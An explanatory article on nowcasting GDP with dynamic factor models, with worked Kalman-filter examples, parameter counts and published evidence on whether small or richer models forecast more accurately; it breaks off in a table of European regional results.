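# Do more complex factor models nowcast better than simple ones?

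## How a factor model produces a nowcast, and what can be added to it

A nowcast is an estimate of a figure for the current or just-ended period, made before the official release. Economists took the word, a contraction of "now" and "forecasting", from meteorology (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013, *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*). They usually nowcast growth in gross domestic product (GDP), and most applications use a dynamic factor model, which reduces many economic indicators to a few common movements, called factors. The basic model is linear and has constant parameters. Economists have since added further factors, drifting trends, changing volatility, separate regimes for recessions, and neural networks. Each addition makes the model more realistic but harder to estimate, so whether it also makes nowcasts more accurate has to be tested.

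### Why GDP has to be nowcast

The third quarter of 2026 ended on 30 September. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP, published its first estimate for the quarter on 29 October. That release, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), put growth at 3.4%. Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3%. Both are annual rates, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. A rate of 3.4% a year corresponds to growth of 0.8% in the quarter itself.

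A revision of 0.9 points is larger than usual but not extreme. From 1996 to 2022, the second estimate differed from the first by an average of 0.5 percentage points, ignoring the sign, and the third differed from the first by 0.6, according to BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023). After the annual updates and the larger revisions made about every five years, the average difference from the first estimate is roughly 1¼ points. Other countries wait as long or longer for a first figure. *Lessons from Nowcasting GDP across the World* (Cascaldi-Garcia, Luciani and Modugno, 2023) gives a delay of about four weeks for the United Kingdom, six for Japan and eight for Canada.

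Plenty of related information arrives sooner. Business surveys come out within the month they describe, employment and industrial production a few weeks later. On 25 November 2026, the day of BEA's second estimate for the third quarter, the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) already showed 2.9% for the fourth, a quarter with more than a month still to run. (GDPNow follows BEA's own method of building GDP up from its components, so it is not a pure factor model.)

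The indicators are published at different times. In the middle of a month, a forecaster may have this month's survey, last month's payrolls and nothing on GDP since the previous quarter. In a table with one row per month, the columns therefore end at different rows, which economists call a "ragged" or "jagged" edge. A forecaster who cuts the table back to the last complete row loses the newest information.

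### From a single index to the nowcast

Factor models were used in macroeconomics well before they were used for nowcasting. Doz and Fuleky's survey traces them to 1977 work by Thomas Sargent and Christopher Sims, which suggested that a few unobserved factors account for much of the movement of the main aggregates. In *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators*, Stock and Watson (1989) used a dynamic factor model to build an index of current economic activity, which was numerically close to the US Department of Commerce's own index. In *A Probability Model of the Coincident Economic Indicators*, Stock and Watson (1991) drew one common factor from four monthly series: employment, income, industrial production and sales. They left out GDP, presumably because it is quarterly. Mariano and Murasawa (2000) found a way to include it in *A New Coincident Index of Business Cycles*.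 The model became a nowcasting tool with *Nowcasting*, in which Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008) updated an estimate of current-quarter GDP at every data release. The 2007 working-paper version condensed about 200 US series, published in 35 releases a month, into two factors.

### The basic model

Take N monthly series, each converted to a growth rate or a change and then standardised. The first equation splits series i in month t into a common part and a part of its own:

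xᵢₜ = λᵢ₁f₁ₜ + … + λᵢᵣfᵣₜ + eᵢₜ

The f's are the r common factors, which nobody observes. The λ's are the loadings, the coefficients that say how strongly a series responds to each factor. The last term, e, is the idiosyncratic component, covering whatever the factors do not explain: a strike at one carmaker, a warm January, sampling error in a survey. A second equation describes how the factors evolve. If F is the list of all r factors,

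Fₜ = A₁Fₜ₋₁ + … + AₚFₜ₋ₚ + uₜ

so this month's factors depend on those of the past p months plus new shocks u. This is an autoregression, and it gives the model its memory: booms and slumps last for a while, so last month's state of the economy is informative about this month's. In the basic model the shocks are normally distributed with a constant variance, and the loadings and the A's never change. The idiosyncratic components may follow autoregressions of their own.

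The model also assumes that the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated with one another, so any movement two series share must come from a factor. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues concede that this is false in a large dataset, but small correlations do little harm because, with many series, the idiosyncratic parts largely cancel out while the common part remains.

Mariano and Murasawa fitted a one-factor model to US data from 1959 to 1998, and their estimates illustrate the parameters. They fixed the loading of monthly GDP growth at 1, so the factor can be read as monthly GDP growth relative to its average. The loading of industrial production is 2.10 and that of employment is 0.48, so when the factor rises by one point, industrial production grows by about two points more and employment by about half a point more. The factor's autoregressive coefficient is 0.56, so a little over half of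 any deviation from average growth carries over into the next month.

To estimate such a model, Giannone and colleagues first computed principal components (weighted averages of the series that capture as much of their joint variation as possible) from the part of the table without gaps. They estimated the parameters from those components, then recomputed the factors from the full ragged table. Later work mostly uses either Bayesian methods or maximum likelihood, with the latter computed by an algorithm that alternates between estimating the factors given the parameters and the parameters given the factors. Both can also estimate the parameters from incomplete data.

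### Linking monthly growth to quarterly GDP

Mariano and Murasawa treat GDP as a monthly series with gaps. GDP has an unobserved growth rate each month, and the published quarterly growth rate is a particular weighted sum of these monthly rates, recorded in the last month of the quarter.

The weights follow from what quarterly growth compares. It sets the level of output over January, February and March against the level over October, November and December. Growth that occurs in January raises all three months of the new quarter and none of the old one, so it counts three times. Growth in February raises two months and growth in March only one. December's growth raises all three months of the new quarter but also one month of the old, which leaves two; November's leaves one. In order from March back to November, therefore,

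quarterly growth = m(Mar) + 2m(Feb) + 3m(Jan) + 2m(Dec) + m(Nov)

where m is monthly growth and the formula holds up to a scaling constant. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues write the weights as 1, 2, 3, 2, 1; Mariano and Murasawa divide them by three. A third of the total weight falls on months before the quarter began. The final month, about which data are scarcest when the quarter ends, carries only a ninth.

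The same method handles the ragged edge. A missing value, such as GDP in February or industrial production for a month not yet published, receives no weight in the estimate of the factors. Giannone and colleagues do this by setting the noise variance of the missing entry to infinity. If a month has no data, the factor estimate is the forecast from the autoregression.

### How a release changes the nowcast

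The Kalman filter, a standard recursive algorithm for estimating unobserved quantities, does the updating. Before a release, the autoregression yields a forecast of the factor, and the loadings turn it into a forecast of each series. When the statistical office publishes a number, the filter takes the difference between the number and its forecast. That surprise is the "news". The estimate of the factor then moves by the surprise times a weight, the Kalman gain. For one factor and one series the gain is

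K = Pλ / (λ²P + R)

where P is the variance of the factor forecast, λ the loading of the series and R the variance of its idiosyncratic shocks. The gain is large when the factor is still uncertain and small when the series is noisy.

The estimates of Mariano and Murasawa supply numbers for an example. Suppose growth was exactly average in every month through December and that the forecaster knows this. The forecast of the January factor is then zero, with a variance of 0.08, and GDP should grow by its average of 0.80% in the first quarter, or about 3.2% at an annual rate. Average growth of industrial production is 0.28% a month, so that is the forecast for January. The published figure turns out to be 0.98%, a surprise of 0.70 points. With a loading of 2.10 and an idiosyncratic variance of 0.26,

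K = (0.08 × 2.10) / (2.10² × 0.08 + 0.26) = 0.168 / 0.613 = 0.27

and the January factor rises by 0.27 × 0.70 = 0.19. Its variance falls from 0.08 to 0.034. Through the autoregression the February factor rises by 0.56 × 0.19 = 0.11 and the March factor by 0.06. Weighted by 1, 2/3 and 1/3, these changes add 0.28 points to quarterly growth. The nowcast goes from 0.80% to 1.08%, or from about 3.2% to 4.4% at an annual rate.

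If industrial production had grown by 0.28%, as forecast, the nowcast would not have changed. If the same surprise had come in the March figure, with the factor known up to February, the revision would have been only 0.06 points, because March growth has little weight in quarterly growth and the quarter has no later months for it to affect.

In practice, other releases for January would already have narrowed the uncertainty before industrial production appeared, so its weight would be smaller. When several releases arrive at once, the nowcast changes by the sum of the surprises, each multiplied by its weight, so a central bank can calculate how much each release contributed. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the update of 20 January 2023, when retail sales and industrial production below the model's forecasts lowered the estimate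 for that quarter. The bridge equation, an older central bank tool, regresses GDP growth on one or a few indicators and fills in their missing months with separate forecasts. It estimates GDP but, as Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues stress, does not forecast all the series jointly, so it cannot show what was surprising in a release given everything published before it.

How much a series improves a nowcast depends as much on when it is published as on how strongly it is linked to GDP. Industrial production has the largest loading relative to its own variability among the four monthly series in Mariano and Murasawa's model, but Giannone and colleagues found that its release did not reduce the uncertainty of their nowcast, because earlier releases already contained most of its information. The group of releases that reduced uncertainty most included the Philadelphia Fed's business survey, which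 is softer information but the first to cover the current month.

### How forecasters measure accuracy

The usual measure of a point nowcast's accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error across quarters. Some studies report the mean squared error without the root, or divide it by the mean squared error of a naive benchmark such as constant growth. A ratio below one means that the model beat the benchmark. Because the errors are squared, a five-point error in one quarter counts as much as one-point errors in 25 quarters, so a single crisis can determine which model appears more accurate.

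A density forecast gives probabilities for all outcomes instead of one number. The New York Fed, for instance, publishes bands meant to contain actual growth with 50% and 68% probability. Two models can produce the same point nowcast with very different uncertainty around it. RMSE doesn't measure this difference, but the log score does. It is the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave to the actual growth rate, and higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the whole forecast distribution was from the outcome, and lower is better. If a forecast puts all its probability on one value, its CRPS equals the absolute error.

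A fair test evaluates a model out of sample, on observations that were not used to estimate it. It should also use only information that forecasters could have had at the time. A vintage is the data as they stood on a given past date. For example, US growth for the third quarter of 2026 is 3.4% in the vintage of 29 October and 4.3% in that of 25 November. The strictest tests rerun a model on successive vintages. Where old vintages no longer exist for every series, researchers use a pseudo real-time test, which imitates past publication delays but uses revised data. Giannone and colleagues ran such a test for 1995 to 2004 with data collected in March 2005. They report that replacing revised GDP with its real-time vintages did not change their results qualitatively, though the other series remained revised.

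The choice of vintage also affects the target. Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed the nowcasts their model would have made for 2006 to 2019 on the day before each advance estimate. The mean squared error was 1.3 against the advance estimate and 2.1 against the third estimate, so the same nowcasts had an RMSE of 1.1 or 1.4 points depending on the target. A gap of that size between two models would look like a substantial improvement. Even when models are compared on the same target, a gap can be due to luck, so researchers also run statistical tests.

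### What can be added

Each proposed addition gives up one simplification of the basic model, here taken with a single factor and one lag.

| Addition | What it relaxes |
|---|---|
| More factors | All series share one common movement |
| More lags | The factor depends only on its value a month ago |
| Lead-lag dynamics | All series respond to the factor in the same month |
| Drifting trend | Average long-run growth never changes |
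| Stochastic volatility | The typical size of shocks never changes |
| Fat tails | Shocks are normally distributed, so extreme ones almost never occur |
| Regime switching | The same parameters hold in expansion and recession |
| Nonlinear links | Series respond to the factor in strict proportion |

The New York Fed's model, relaunched in 2023, includes the first six. Almuzara and colleagues give it a global factor that affects all 35 series, one factor each for surveys, labour-market data and prices, and a fifth for the pandemic that is active only from March to September 2020. The factors have four lags, and each can depend on past values of the others, so surveys, for example, may lead the labour market. Trend growth follows a random walk, so this month's trend is last month's plus a small random step. The logarithm of each shock variance also follows a random walk, and an occasional shock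 can be two to five times its normal size.

Changing volatility affects the nowcast itself as well as its probability bands, because the variances enter the Kalman gain. In the example above, doubling the idiosyncratic variance of industrial production would cut the revision of quarterly growth from 0.28 to 0.20 points. *Asymmetric uncertainty* (2020) extends the idea of common factors from the average of the series to their dispersion and skewness, so that the risks around a nowcast can be greater on one side than the other.

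Kim and Nelson, in *Business Cycle Turning Points, a New Coincident Index*, added regime switching to a factor model by combining Stock and Watson's index with James Hamilton's 1989 model of an economy that jumps between states. Nonlinear links are the most recent addition and take the most varied forms. *Bridging Dynamic Factor Models and Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Nowcasting GDP* (2024) joins a factor model to a neural network. It also describes a Bank of Korea system that uses a factor model only to fill gaps in the data and a neural network to produce the nowcast.

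### Counting the parameters

Miranda, Poncela and Ruiz (2021), in *Dynamic factor models*, give a formula for the size of the linear model. With r factors, p lags and N series, it has

r²p + N(r + 1)

parameters. The first term counts the autoregressive coefficients, since each of the r factors can depend on all r factors at each of p lags. The second counts r loadings and one idiosyncratic variance for every series. The variance of the factor shocks does not appear because the model fixes it at one; otherwise one could double a factor, halve its loadings and change nothing. For 30 series the formula gives:

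| Factors | Lags | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 61 |
| 1 | 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 1 | 205 |
| 5 | 4 | 280 |

Extra lags add very few parameters with one factor and many more with five, but most of the growth in the parameter count comes from the loadings. The count is approximate, because letting each idiosyncratic component depend on its own previous value adds 30 parameters, while the restrictions needed to tell five factors apart remove ten. Modellers can also reduce the number of parameters by making assumptions. In the New York Fed's earlier model, each factor depended only on its own past, which with five factors and four lags would mean 20 autoregressive coefficients instead of 100. Series that load on only some of the factors also need fewer loadings.

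The formula does not cover drifting trends and volatilities. Stochastic volatility adds only one fixed parameter per series, the speed at which the variance drifts, but it also requires an estimate of that variance for every month in the sample.

Even 280 is far fewer than the 900 coefficients per lag needed if each of 30 series depends directly on the past values of all 30. Giannone and colleagues used factors to avoid this, because errors in estimating so many parameters would spoil the forecast. Each added factor brings more parameters to estimate, which reduces this advantage.

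## The case for small models with constant parameters

The main argument for small models is that errors in estimating the parameters carry over into the nowcast. Ordinary regression shows how large the resulting loss of accuracy is.

### What an extra coefficient costs

Suppose that GDP growth depends on the indicators in some fixed way, plus a shock that nobody could have foreseen from them. A forecaster estimates a model on past quarters and applies it to a new one. Averaged over all the samples the forecaster might have had,

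expected squared error = σ² + bias² + variance

Here σ² is the variance of the unforeseeable shock, which is the same for every model that uses these indicators. Bias is how far off the model would be on average, for example because it treats a nonlinear economy as linear. Variance is how much the forecast would differ from sample to sample, since each sample gives somewhat different coefficients. Adding structure usually reduces the bias and increases the variance.

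In a regression with k coefficients and T quarters, the variance term has a simple size. Least squares chooses the coefficients that fit the sample best, and in doing so it fits some of the shocks as well. If the regression leaves out nothing relevant, the average squared error is about

σ²(1 − k/T) in the sample

σ²(1 + k/T) in new quarters

Each extra coefficient adds about σ²/T to the out-of-sample mean squared error, and it improves the in-sample fit by about the same amount even when its true value is zero. With 80 quarters of data (20 years), that is 1/80 of the error variance σ², or 1.25%. Including the coefficient improves nowcasts only if it removes more than 1/80 of the remaining error variance.

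The table starts from a small model with a mean squared error of 2.00. This is an RMSE of 1.4 percentage points at an annual rate, about what the New York Fed's model achieved against the third GDP estimate. The table shows the new mean squared error when a forecaster with 80 quarters of data adds ten coefficients, under three assumptions about how much of the 2.00 the new terms can really explain. It ignores estimation error in the coefficients that both models share.

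| Variance the ten terms really explain | Error in the sample | Error in new quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.15 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| 0.30 | 1.49 | 1.91 |

The in-sample error falls in every row. In the middle row, the larger model is correct, but the small model forecasts better even though it wrongly sets ten coefficients to zero. The ten terms improve the forecast only if they explain more than about 11% of the small model's error variance (0.22).

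The penalty grows faster than k/T when k is large relative to T. With normally distributed indicators, it is k/(T − k − 1), so estimating 40 coefficients from 80 quarters would double the error variance instead of raising it by half. Once the coefficients outnumber the observations, least squares has no unique solution.

Similar arithmetic supports constant parameters. A forecaster who suspects that the economy has changed might use only the last 20 quarters. T then falls from 80 to 20, and estimating each coefficient adds 5% of the variance to the expected squared error instead of 1.25%. Models with drifting parameters also give old observations less weight, but more gradually. Reducing that weight improves the forecast only if the parameters have moved far enough to make the old observations misleading.

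### Why a raw parameter count overstates the cost

A model of 30 series with five factors and four lags has about 280 parameters, but most of them are loadings and variances of series other than GDP, which can be estimated from each series' own monthly history. An error in the loading of retail sales distorts the factor only in proportion to the weight of retail sales in it, and errors in 30 loadings partly cancel. Each added factor adds just one coefficient to the GDP equation, which directly raises the error variance by about 1/80 of σ². Not knowing the factor exactly raises it further. If each of the 280 parameters raised the error variance by 1/80 of σ², the total would be 4.5 times σ², and nobody would use such models.

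How large this loss is depends on the size of the panel. Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, cite a theorem that when factors are estimated by principal components, the estimation error becomes negligible for forecasting as √T/N approaches zero, where T is the number of periods and N is the number of series. With 240 months of data, √T/N is 0.10 for 150 series, 0.52 for 30 and 3.9 for four. The theorem gives no threshold, but it is a safer guide for a central bank's large panel than for a model of four indicators.

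Simulations show that estimating the loadings also adds uncertainty. In *More is not always better*, Poncela and Ruiz (2012) separated the uncertainty about a factor into the part that would remain if the forecaster knew all the parameters and the part that comes from estimating them. At sample sizes typical of macroeconomics, parameter estimation could account for a large share of the total, and the uncertainty from it could even grow as they added series. The extra loadings therefore add some uncertainty, but less than their number implies.

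A small model also saves parameters by assuming that the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated over time and across series. Miranda and colleagues summarise the theory on how much harm this assumption does when it is false. Catherine Doz, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin proved in 2011 that the factors estimated by a two-step method (principal components, then the Kalman filter) still converge to the true ones as the numbers of series and months both grow. In 2012 they extended the proof to maximum likelihood. Matteo Barigozzi and Matteo Luciani later showed that, with N series and T months, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N or 1/√T, whichever is larger. With 30 series and 240 months, the number of series therefore limits accuracy more than the number of months does.

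This justifies a simple treatment of the idiosyncratic components, but not every simplification. The theorem assumes that these components are only weakly correlated with each other, and it does not cover a missing factor or loadings that have changed. It also applies only to estimates of the factors. If GDP's own idiosyncratic component is autocorrelated, a model that ignores this autocorrelation loses information about GDP, however well it estimates the factors.

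### More factors and lags with 128 US series

Miranda and colleagues tested whether these choices matter. They used 128 monthly US series from 1983 to 2020, a standard data set for factor models. They left out the years before 1983 because the Federal Reserve changed its policy rule in 1982, and such a break causes statistical criteria to overestimate the number of factors.

Even so, the criteria, which are formulas that weigh better fit against more factors, gave widely different results. One selected a single factor, another five and a third seven. Earlier researchers using the same data over other periods had mostly chosen seven, but sometimes four or one. A plot of the variance explained by each successive factor showed one clear factor and no obvious place to stop after it. The authors therefore compared models with one and three factors, each with one and three lags.

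The richer models did clearly better in likelihood tests. In the one-factor model, going from one lag to three raised the log-likelihood by 47 points, where a rise of 3 would have been significant at the 5% level. Going from one factor to three raised it by more than 8,000 points and added about 250 loadings. The model's own estimate of the uncertainty about the first factor also fell by about half.

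The first factor hardly changed across the specifications and estimation methods, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between any two versions. The authors then used the factors to forecast industrial production and the change in inflation one month ahead, from January 2017 to December 2020. Each forecasting regression contained four lags of the target and four of every factor. The table gives mean squared errors for standardised series.

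| Target and period | Method | 1 factor, 1 lag | 1 factor, 3 lags | 3 factors, 1 lag | 3 factors, 3 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production, 2017–19 | Two-step | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Production, 2017–19 | Maximum likelihood | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Production, 2017–20 | Two-step | 3.16 | 3.24 | 3.17 | 3.25 |
| Production, 2017–20 | Maximum likelihood | 2.37 | 2.51 | 2.95 | 3.16 |
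| Inflation, 2017–19 | Two-step | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Inflation, 2017–19 | Maximum likelihood | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Inflation, 2017–20 | Two-step | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Inflation, 2017–20 | Maximum likelihood | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In this table, three factors never produced a smaller error than one with the same number of lags. Extra lags never helped with production, though they sometimes helped slightly with inflation. With plain principal components, which involve no choice of lags, three factors did forecast production slightly better than one. The errors were 0.59 against 0.61 up to 2019, and 5.09 against 5.62 with 2020 included. Both of the errors that include 2020 are far above those in the table, so the estimation method mattered more than the number of factors.

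In the inflation regressions on past data, the second lags of all three factors were statistically significant, so a forecaster who relied on significance tests would have kept them. But they did not improve the out-of-sample forecasts from either method in the table.

The size of the differences is less informative. Going from one factor to three adds eight coefficients to the forecasting regression, which by the rule above should raise the error by roughly 2% with about 400 months of data. For production up to 2019, the errors rose by 0 to 2% with two-step estimation and by 8 to 10% with maximum likelihood. But there are only 36 forecasts up to 2019 and 48 in all, and the authors call the figures "merely descriptive". With 36 independent, normally distributed errors, the standard error of a mean squared error is about 24% of its value. The comparison between two models is somewhat more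 precise, because their errors move together. When the period is extended through 2020, the 12 months of that year account for 84% of the best production model's squared error, so the results for the longer period mostly reflect how each specification handled one collapse and rebound.

The test is also limited to monthly target series, rather than GDP, and to models with constant parameters. It is evidence against adding factors and lags based on in-sample tests, but not against allowing trends to drift or volatility to change.

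### Small and large data sets

A model can also be small because it uses few series. If a forecaster knew all the parameters, adding a series could not make the Kalman filter's estimate of the factor worse, because the filter could give the series a weight close to zero. Poncela and Ruiz show that this holds even when the idiosyncratic components are strongly correlated with one another, as long as they are not very persistent. However, the benefit of each new series soon becomes marginal.

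In the January example from the previous section, the figure for industrial production reduced the variance of the factor from 0.08 to 0.034. Ten equally informative series with independent noise would reduce it to 0.0055, and 40 would reduce it to 0.0014. The first ten remove 93% of the initial uncertainty, and the next 30 remove only another 5%. Even if we knew the factor exactly, we would still be uncertain about the part of GDP growth that it does not explain.

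Extra series can make the estimate of the factor worse when the weights are imperfect. Boivin and Ng explain this with the variance of an average. Suppose ten series measure the factor with independent noise of variance 1. The noise in their average has a variance of 0.10. Adding ten series with a noise variance of 4 raises it to 0.125. Weighting each series by the inverse of its noise variance would instead lower it to 0.08. Principal components do not weight series this way, and they are less precise the more the series differ in noisiness and the more their noise is correlated.

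Macroeconomic data sets have both problems. Researchers assemble them from a few broad categories, such as production, prices and interest rates, and can always add more subseries. A second measure of factory output that repeats the errors of the first adds no information. In the panel of 147 US series that Boivin and Ng used, 115 had idiosyncratic components with correlations above 0.5 with those of other series. Including many price series can also turn a minor common movement into a leading factor, so that the factor that helps to forecast output ranks lower.

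The paper then forecasts eight US series with factors from the full panel and from selected parts of it. Factors from as few as 40 prescreened series often forecast as well as factors from all 147, or better. Giving noisy series less weight without dropping them also improved the forecasts, so the problem was partly how principal components use the data, not only the amount of data.

Alvarez, Camacho and Pérez-Quirós (2016), in *Finite sample performance of small versus large scale dynamic factor models*, sorted 147 US indicators into 13 categories and built a small model from one representative of each. It forecast satisfactorily, and in some cases better than the large model. In their simulations, small models had the advantage when series within a category shared much of their noise, when some categories were over-represented and, above all, when the factor or the idiosyncratic components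 were persistent. Persistence probably matters because a slow-moving series contains fewer independent observations than data points.

Poncela and Ruiz list other estimates of how many series are enough. One study found no gain in predictive accuracy beyond 40 series, another found none beyond 50, and a study of euro-area GDP found the best results with 12 to 20. *Small versus big-data factor extraction in Dynamic Factor Models*, by Poncela Blanco and Ruiz, reports that factors estimated from data sets of different sizes are highly correlated.

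These results support choosing series carefully more than they support using few of them. Choosing the 13 or 40 series by their past forecasting success can fit noise in the past data, just as an extra coefficient can. The case against a large panel is weaker for a model that estimates each series' noise and weights the series accordingly, although the extra parameters still add estimation error.

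### Linking small models for Austria

A forecaster can also use many series but keep each model small. In *Macroeconometric forecasting using a cluster of dynamic factor models*, Glocker and Kaniovski (2021) did this for Austria with about 80 variables in 25 models. Sixteen of the models each forecast one item, such as goods exports or construction investment, and nine add items up into totals such as GDP. The models are linked in one direction. For instance, the forecast of goods exports enters the model for manufacturing, whose forecast enters the model for equipment investment. Glocker and Kaniovski chose most of the links with Granger causality tests, which check whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another.

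They compared the cluster with other models in a pseudo real-time test for 2007 to 2018. The errors below are RMSEs for annual GDP growth, divided by its standard deviation.

| Model | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster (average of three GDP measures) | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| Single small factor model | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| Single large factor model | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Autoregression of GDP growth | 0.58 | 1.27 |

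At the short horizon, the one relevant to nowcasting, the cluster had the smallest error, and the small factor model was more accurate than the large one. The large model's ranking reversed at four quarters, but an error near 1 at that horizon means that always forecasting average growth would have been about as accurate.

Glocker and Kaniovski present this as a win over models with richer dynamics, but they compared the cluster with different kinds of model, not with a version of the cluster that had further dynamics. The large factor model was also at a disadvantage because it needed data without gaps, so they estimated it on quarterly averages starting only in 2007, while the cluster used monthly data from 1996. They also selected the cluster's variables by out-of-sample error, with no separate earlier period for the selection, which makes the cluster's errors look smaller than a forecaster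 could have expected at the time. They selected the single small model's variables in a similar way, so the gap between 0.41 and 0.50 is the most trustworthy.

Even that gap does not entirely favour simplicity. The cluster is more elaborate than a single small model, and a few links between components of GDP, chosen partly on economic grounds, contributed to its accuracy. Removing these links raised the one-quarter error of the average GDP forecast by 15%. But adding more indicators did not further improve most of the individual models.

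### One business survey against a factor model

The simplest alternative to a factor model is a regression on a single indicator. Lombardi and Maier (2010), in *‘Lean’ versus ‘Rich’ Data Sets*, predicted euro-area GDP growth from its own past and the Purchasing Managers' Index (PMI), a monthly survey of companies on whether business is improving. The PMI comes out one working day after the month ends and is rarely revised. They compared this regression with a dynamic factor model with five factors, estimated on GDP and its components plus monthly indicators for the euro area and 12 member countries. These indicators included the PMI, so the factor model used all the information in the simpler model and much more.

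This was also a pseudo real-time test. The table shows the factor model's RMSE for the euro area divided by the PMI model's, so a figure below 1 means the factor model was more accurate. The first GDP release came about two months after the quarter ended, so GDP for each quarter still had to be estimated until then.

| Estimate | Up to 2007 | 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Current quarter, made in month 1 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
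| Current quarter, made in month 2 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| Current quarter, made in month 3 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Previous quarter, made in month 1 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Previous quarter, made in month 2 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

In the calm period the factor model was more accurate throughout, and its advantage for the current quarter was statistically significant in the first two months. In the recession it was clearly more accurate only for the quarter that had just ended. For the current quarter it was more accurate in two months out of three, but none of the differences was significant. The samples are short. The calm period is dated 2000–2007, but the first estimation sample runs to March 2005, so the forecasts cover less than three years. The recession period covers eight quarters.

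Results for individual countries were less favourable to the factor model. Counting the euro area and the 12 countries together, the PMI model had the smaller error in 91 of 156 comparisons for the current and next quarters of 2008 and 2009. In the calm period it had the smaller error in 74 of 208, a count that also includes estimates for the previous quarter. More data did not help the factor model in the recession either. Its error was larger than the PMI model's in 64% of the comparisons where it included monthly indicators for each country, and in 53% of those where it used only indicators for the euro area.

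Lombardi and Maier attribute the PMI's success to its speed. Their first factor follows the PMI closely but reacts more slowly, with a monthly autoregressive coefficient of 0.93 against 0.88. After six months, 65% of a shock to the factor remains, compared with 46% of a shock to the PMI. An average over many indicators includes some that turn late, which matters mainly when output collapses. They also note that the recession hit manufacturing especially hard, and the PMI covers manufacturing well. A downturn that began in housing might have shown up much less in the PMI.

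They also varied the number of factors for the euro area in 2008 and 2009, using the smaller data set. For the current quarter, one factor did better than five in the first two months and about equally well in the third. Its ratios to the PMI model were 0.79, 0.99 and 0.92, compared with 0.93, 1.11 and 0.90 for five factors. For the previous quarter, more factors did better. One factor gave ratios of 1.03 and 0.95, roughly level with the PMI model, while ten gave 0.63 and 0.43. Once most of a quarter's data had arrived, the additional factors provided information about an unusual recession. Earlier in the quarter, when the model had to forecast the missing months, they helped little or made the nowcast worse.

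### Simplicity in other kinds of forecasting

General forecasting research gives some support to the case for simple methods. In a 2015 review of 32 papers, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong found none in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity, and in the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared methods on large collections of mostly business and economic series in the early M competitions, and also found that sophisticated methods did not reliably beat simple ones. Critics object that Green and Armstrong define a method as simple if its users can understand it, which is not the same as having few parameters, and that most series in the early competitions were short and forecast one at a time. More complex methods did better in later rounds. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network won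 the fourth, in 2018, and machine-learning methods trained on thousands of related sales series led the fifth, in 2020. Those methods could learn shared parameters from all the series at once, much as a factor model learns from its whole panel. A GDP nowcaster also has many related indicators, but has to learn how they translate into growth from a single GDP series with four new observations a year.

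## The case for more factors

An extra factor adds only one coefficient to the GDP equation. Economists who favour several factors think it is worth estimating, because the indicators in a nowcasting panel have more than one common movement. Surveys, labour-market series and prices each tend to turn as a group, and not always at the same time as output. A one-factor model has to treat a group's movement either as a movement of the whole economy or as noise specific to each series, and either mistake distorts the nowcast.

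### What a single factor leaves out

With one factor, the common parts of any two series are proportional. In Mariano and Murasawa's model, for example, the common part of production growth is always 4.4 times that of employment growth, whatever caused the boom or slump.

Suppose, for example, that the activity factor has a variance of 1 before the month's data arrive. Ten surveys respond to it one for one. They also share swings in optimism or pessimism that are unrelated to output, with a variance of 0.5, and each survey has its own noise, also with a variance of 0.5. A one-factor model treats the shared optimism as part of each survey's own noise, so it assumes that averaging the ten surveys shrinks their error variance from 1 to 0.1. But the shared optimism does not average out, so the error variance of the average is actually 0.55.

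The surveys now average one point above forecast. Later, five output series with independent noise of variance 1 match the original forecast on average. The table gives the estimate of the activity factor, which started at zero.

| Data so far | One factor | Activity factor and survey factor |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Surveys and output series | 0.63 | 0.23 |

The one-factor model's nowcast moves too much in response to the surveys, and the model then gives too little weight to the output data that contradict them. The model also underestimates its own error. After the surveys, its estimated error variance is 0.09, but the true figure is 0.46. The two-factor model's error variance is 0.35.

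This example assumes the one-factor model has the right loadings. Estimating the loadings can make the distortion worse, because the single factor that best fits a panel full of surveys will partly measure optimism. But if two groups of series differ only in their timing, one factor with lags can replace two.

### Output in 162 European regions

The need for several factors is clearest when a model must track many targets at once. *Nowcasting economic activity in European regions using a mixed-frequency dynamic factor model* (Barbaglia, Frattarolo and colleagues, 2024) estimates annual growth of gross value added, a measure of output close to GDP, in 162 regions of 12 euro-area countries. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes the regional figures once a year with a two-year delay. The model uses quarterly national data to estimate growth in the meantime.

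They ran a separate model for each country, trying one to ten factors, or up to the number of regions if the country had fewer than ten. The table shows the CRPS, the score for density forecasts, for the seven countries where they tried all ten. The scores are averaged over 2016 to 2021 and divided by that of a random walk in the growth rate, so a figure below 1 means the factor model was better.

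| Country | 1 factor | Best number | 10 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1.03 | 0.75 (4 factors) | 1.07 |
| France | 1.11 | 0.76 (6) | 0.86 |
| Germany | 1.15 | 0.74 (7) | 0.83 |
| Greece | 0.55 | 0.40 (6) | 0.48 |
| Italy | 1.00 | 0.73 (5) | 0.86 |
| Netherlands | 1.27 | 0.88 (7) | 0.94 |
| Spain | 1.42 | 0.95 (7) | 1.02 |

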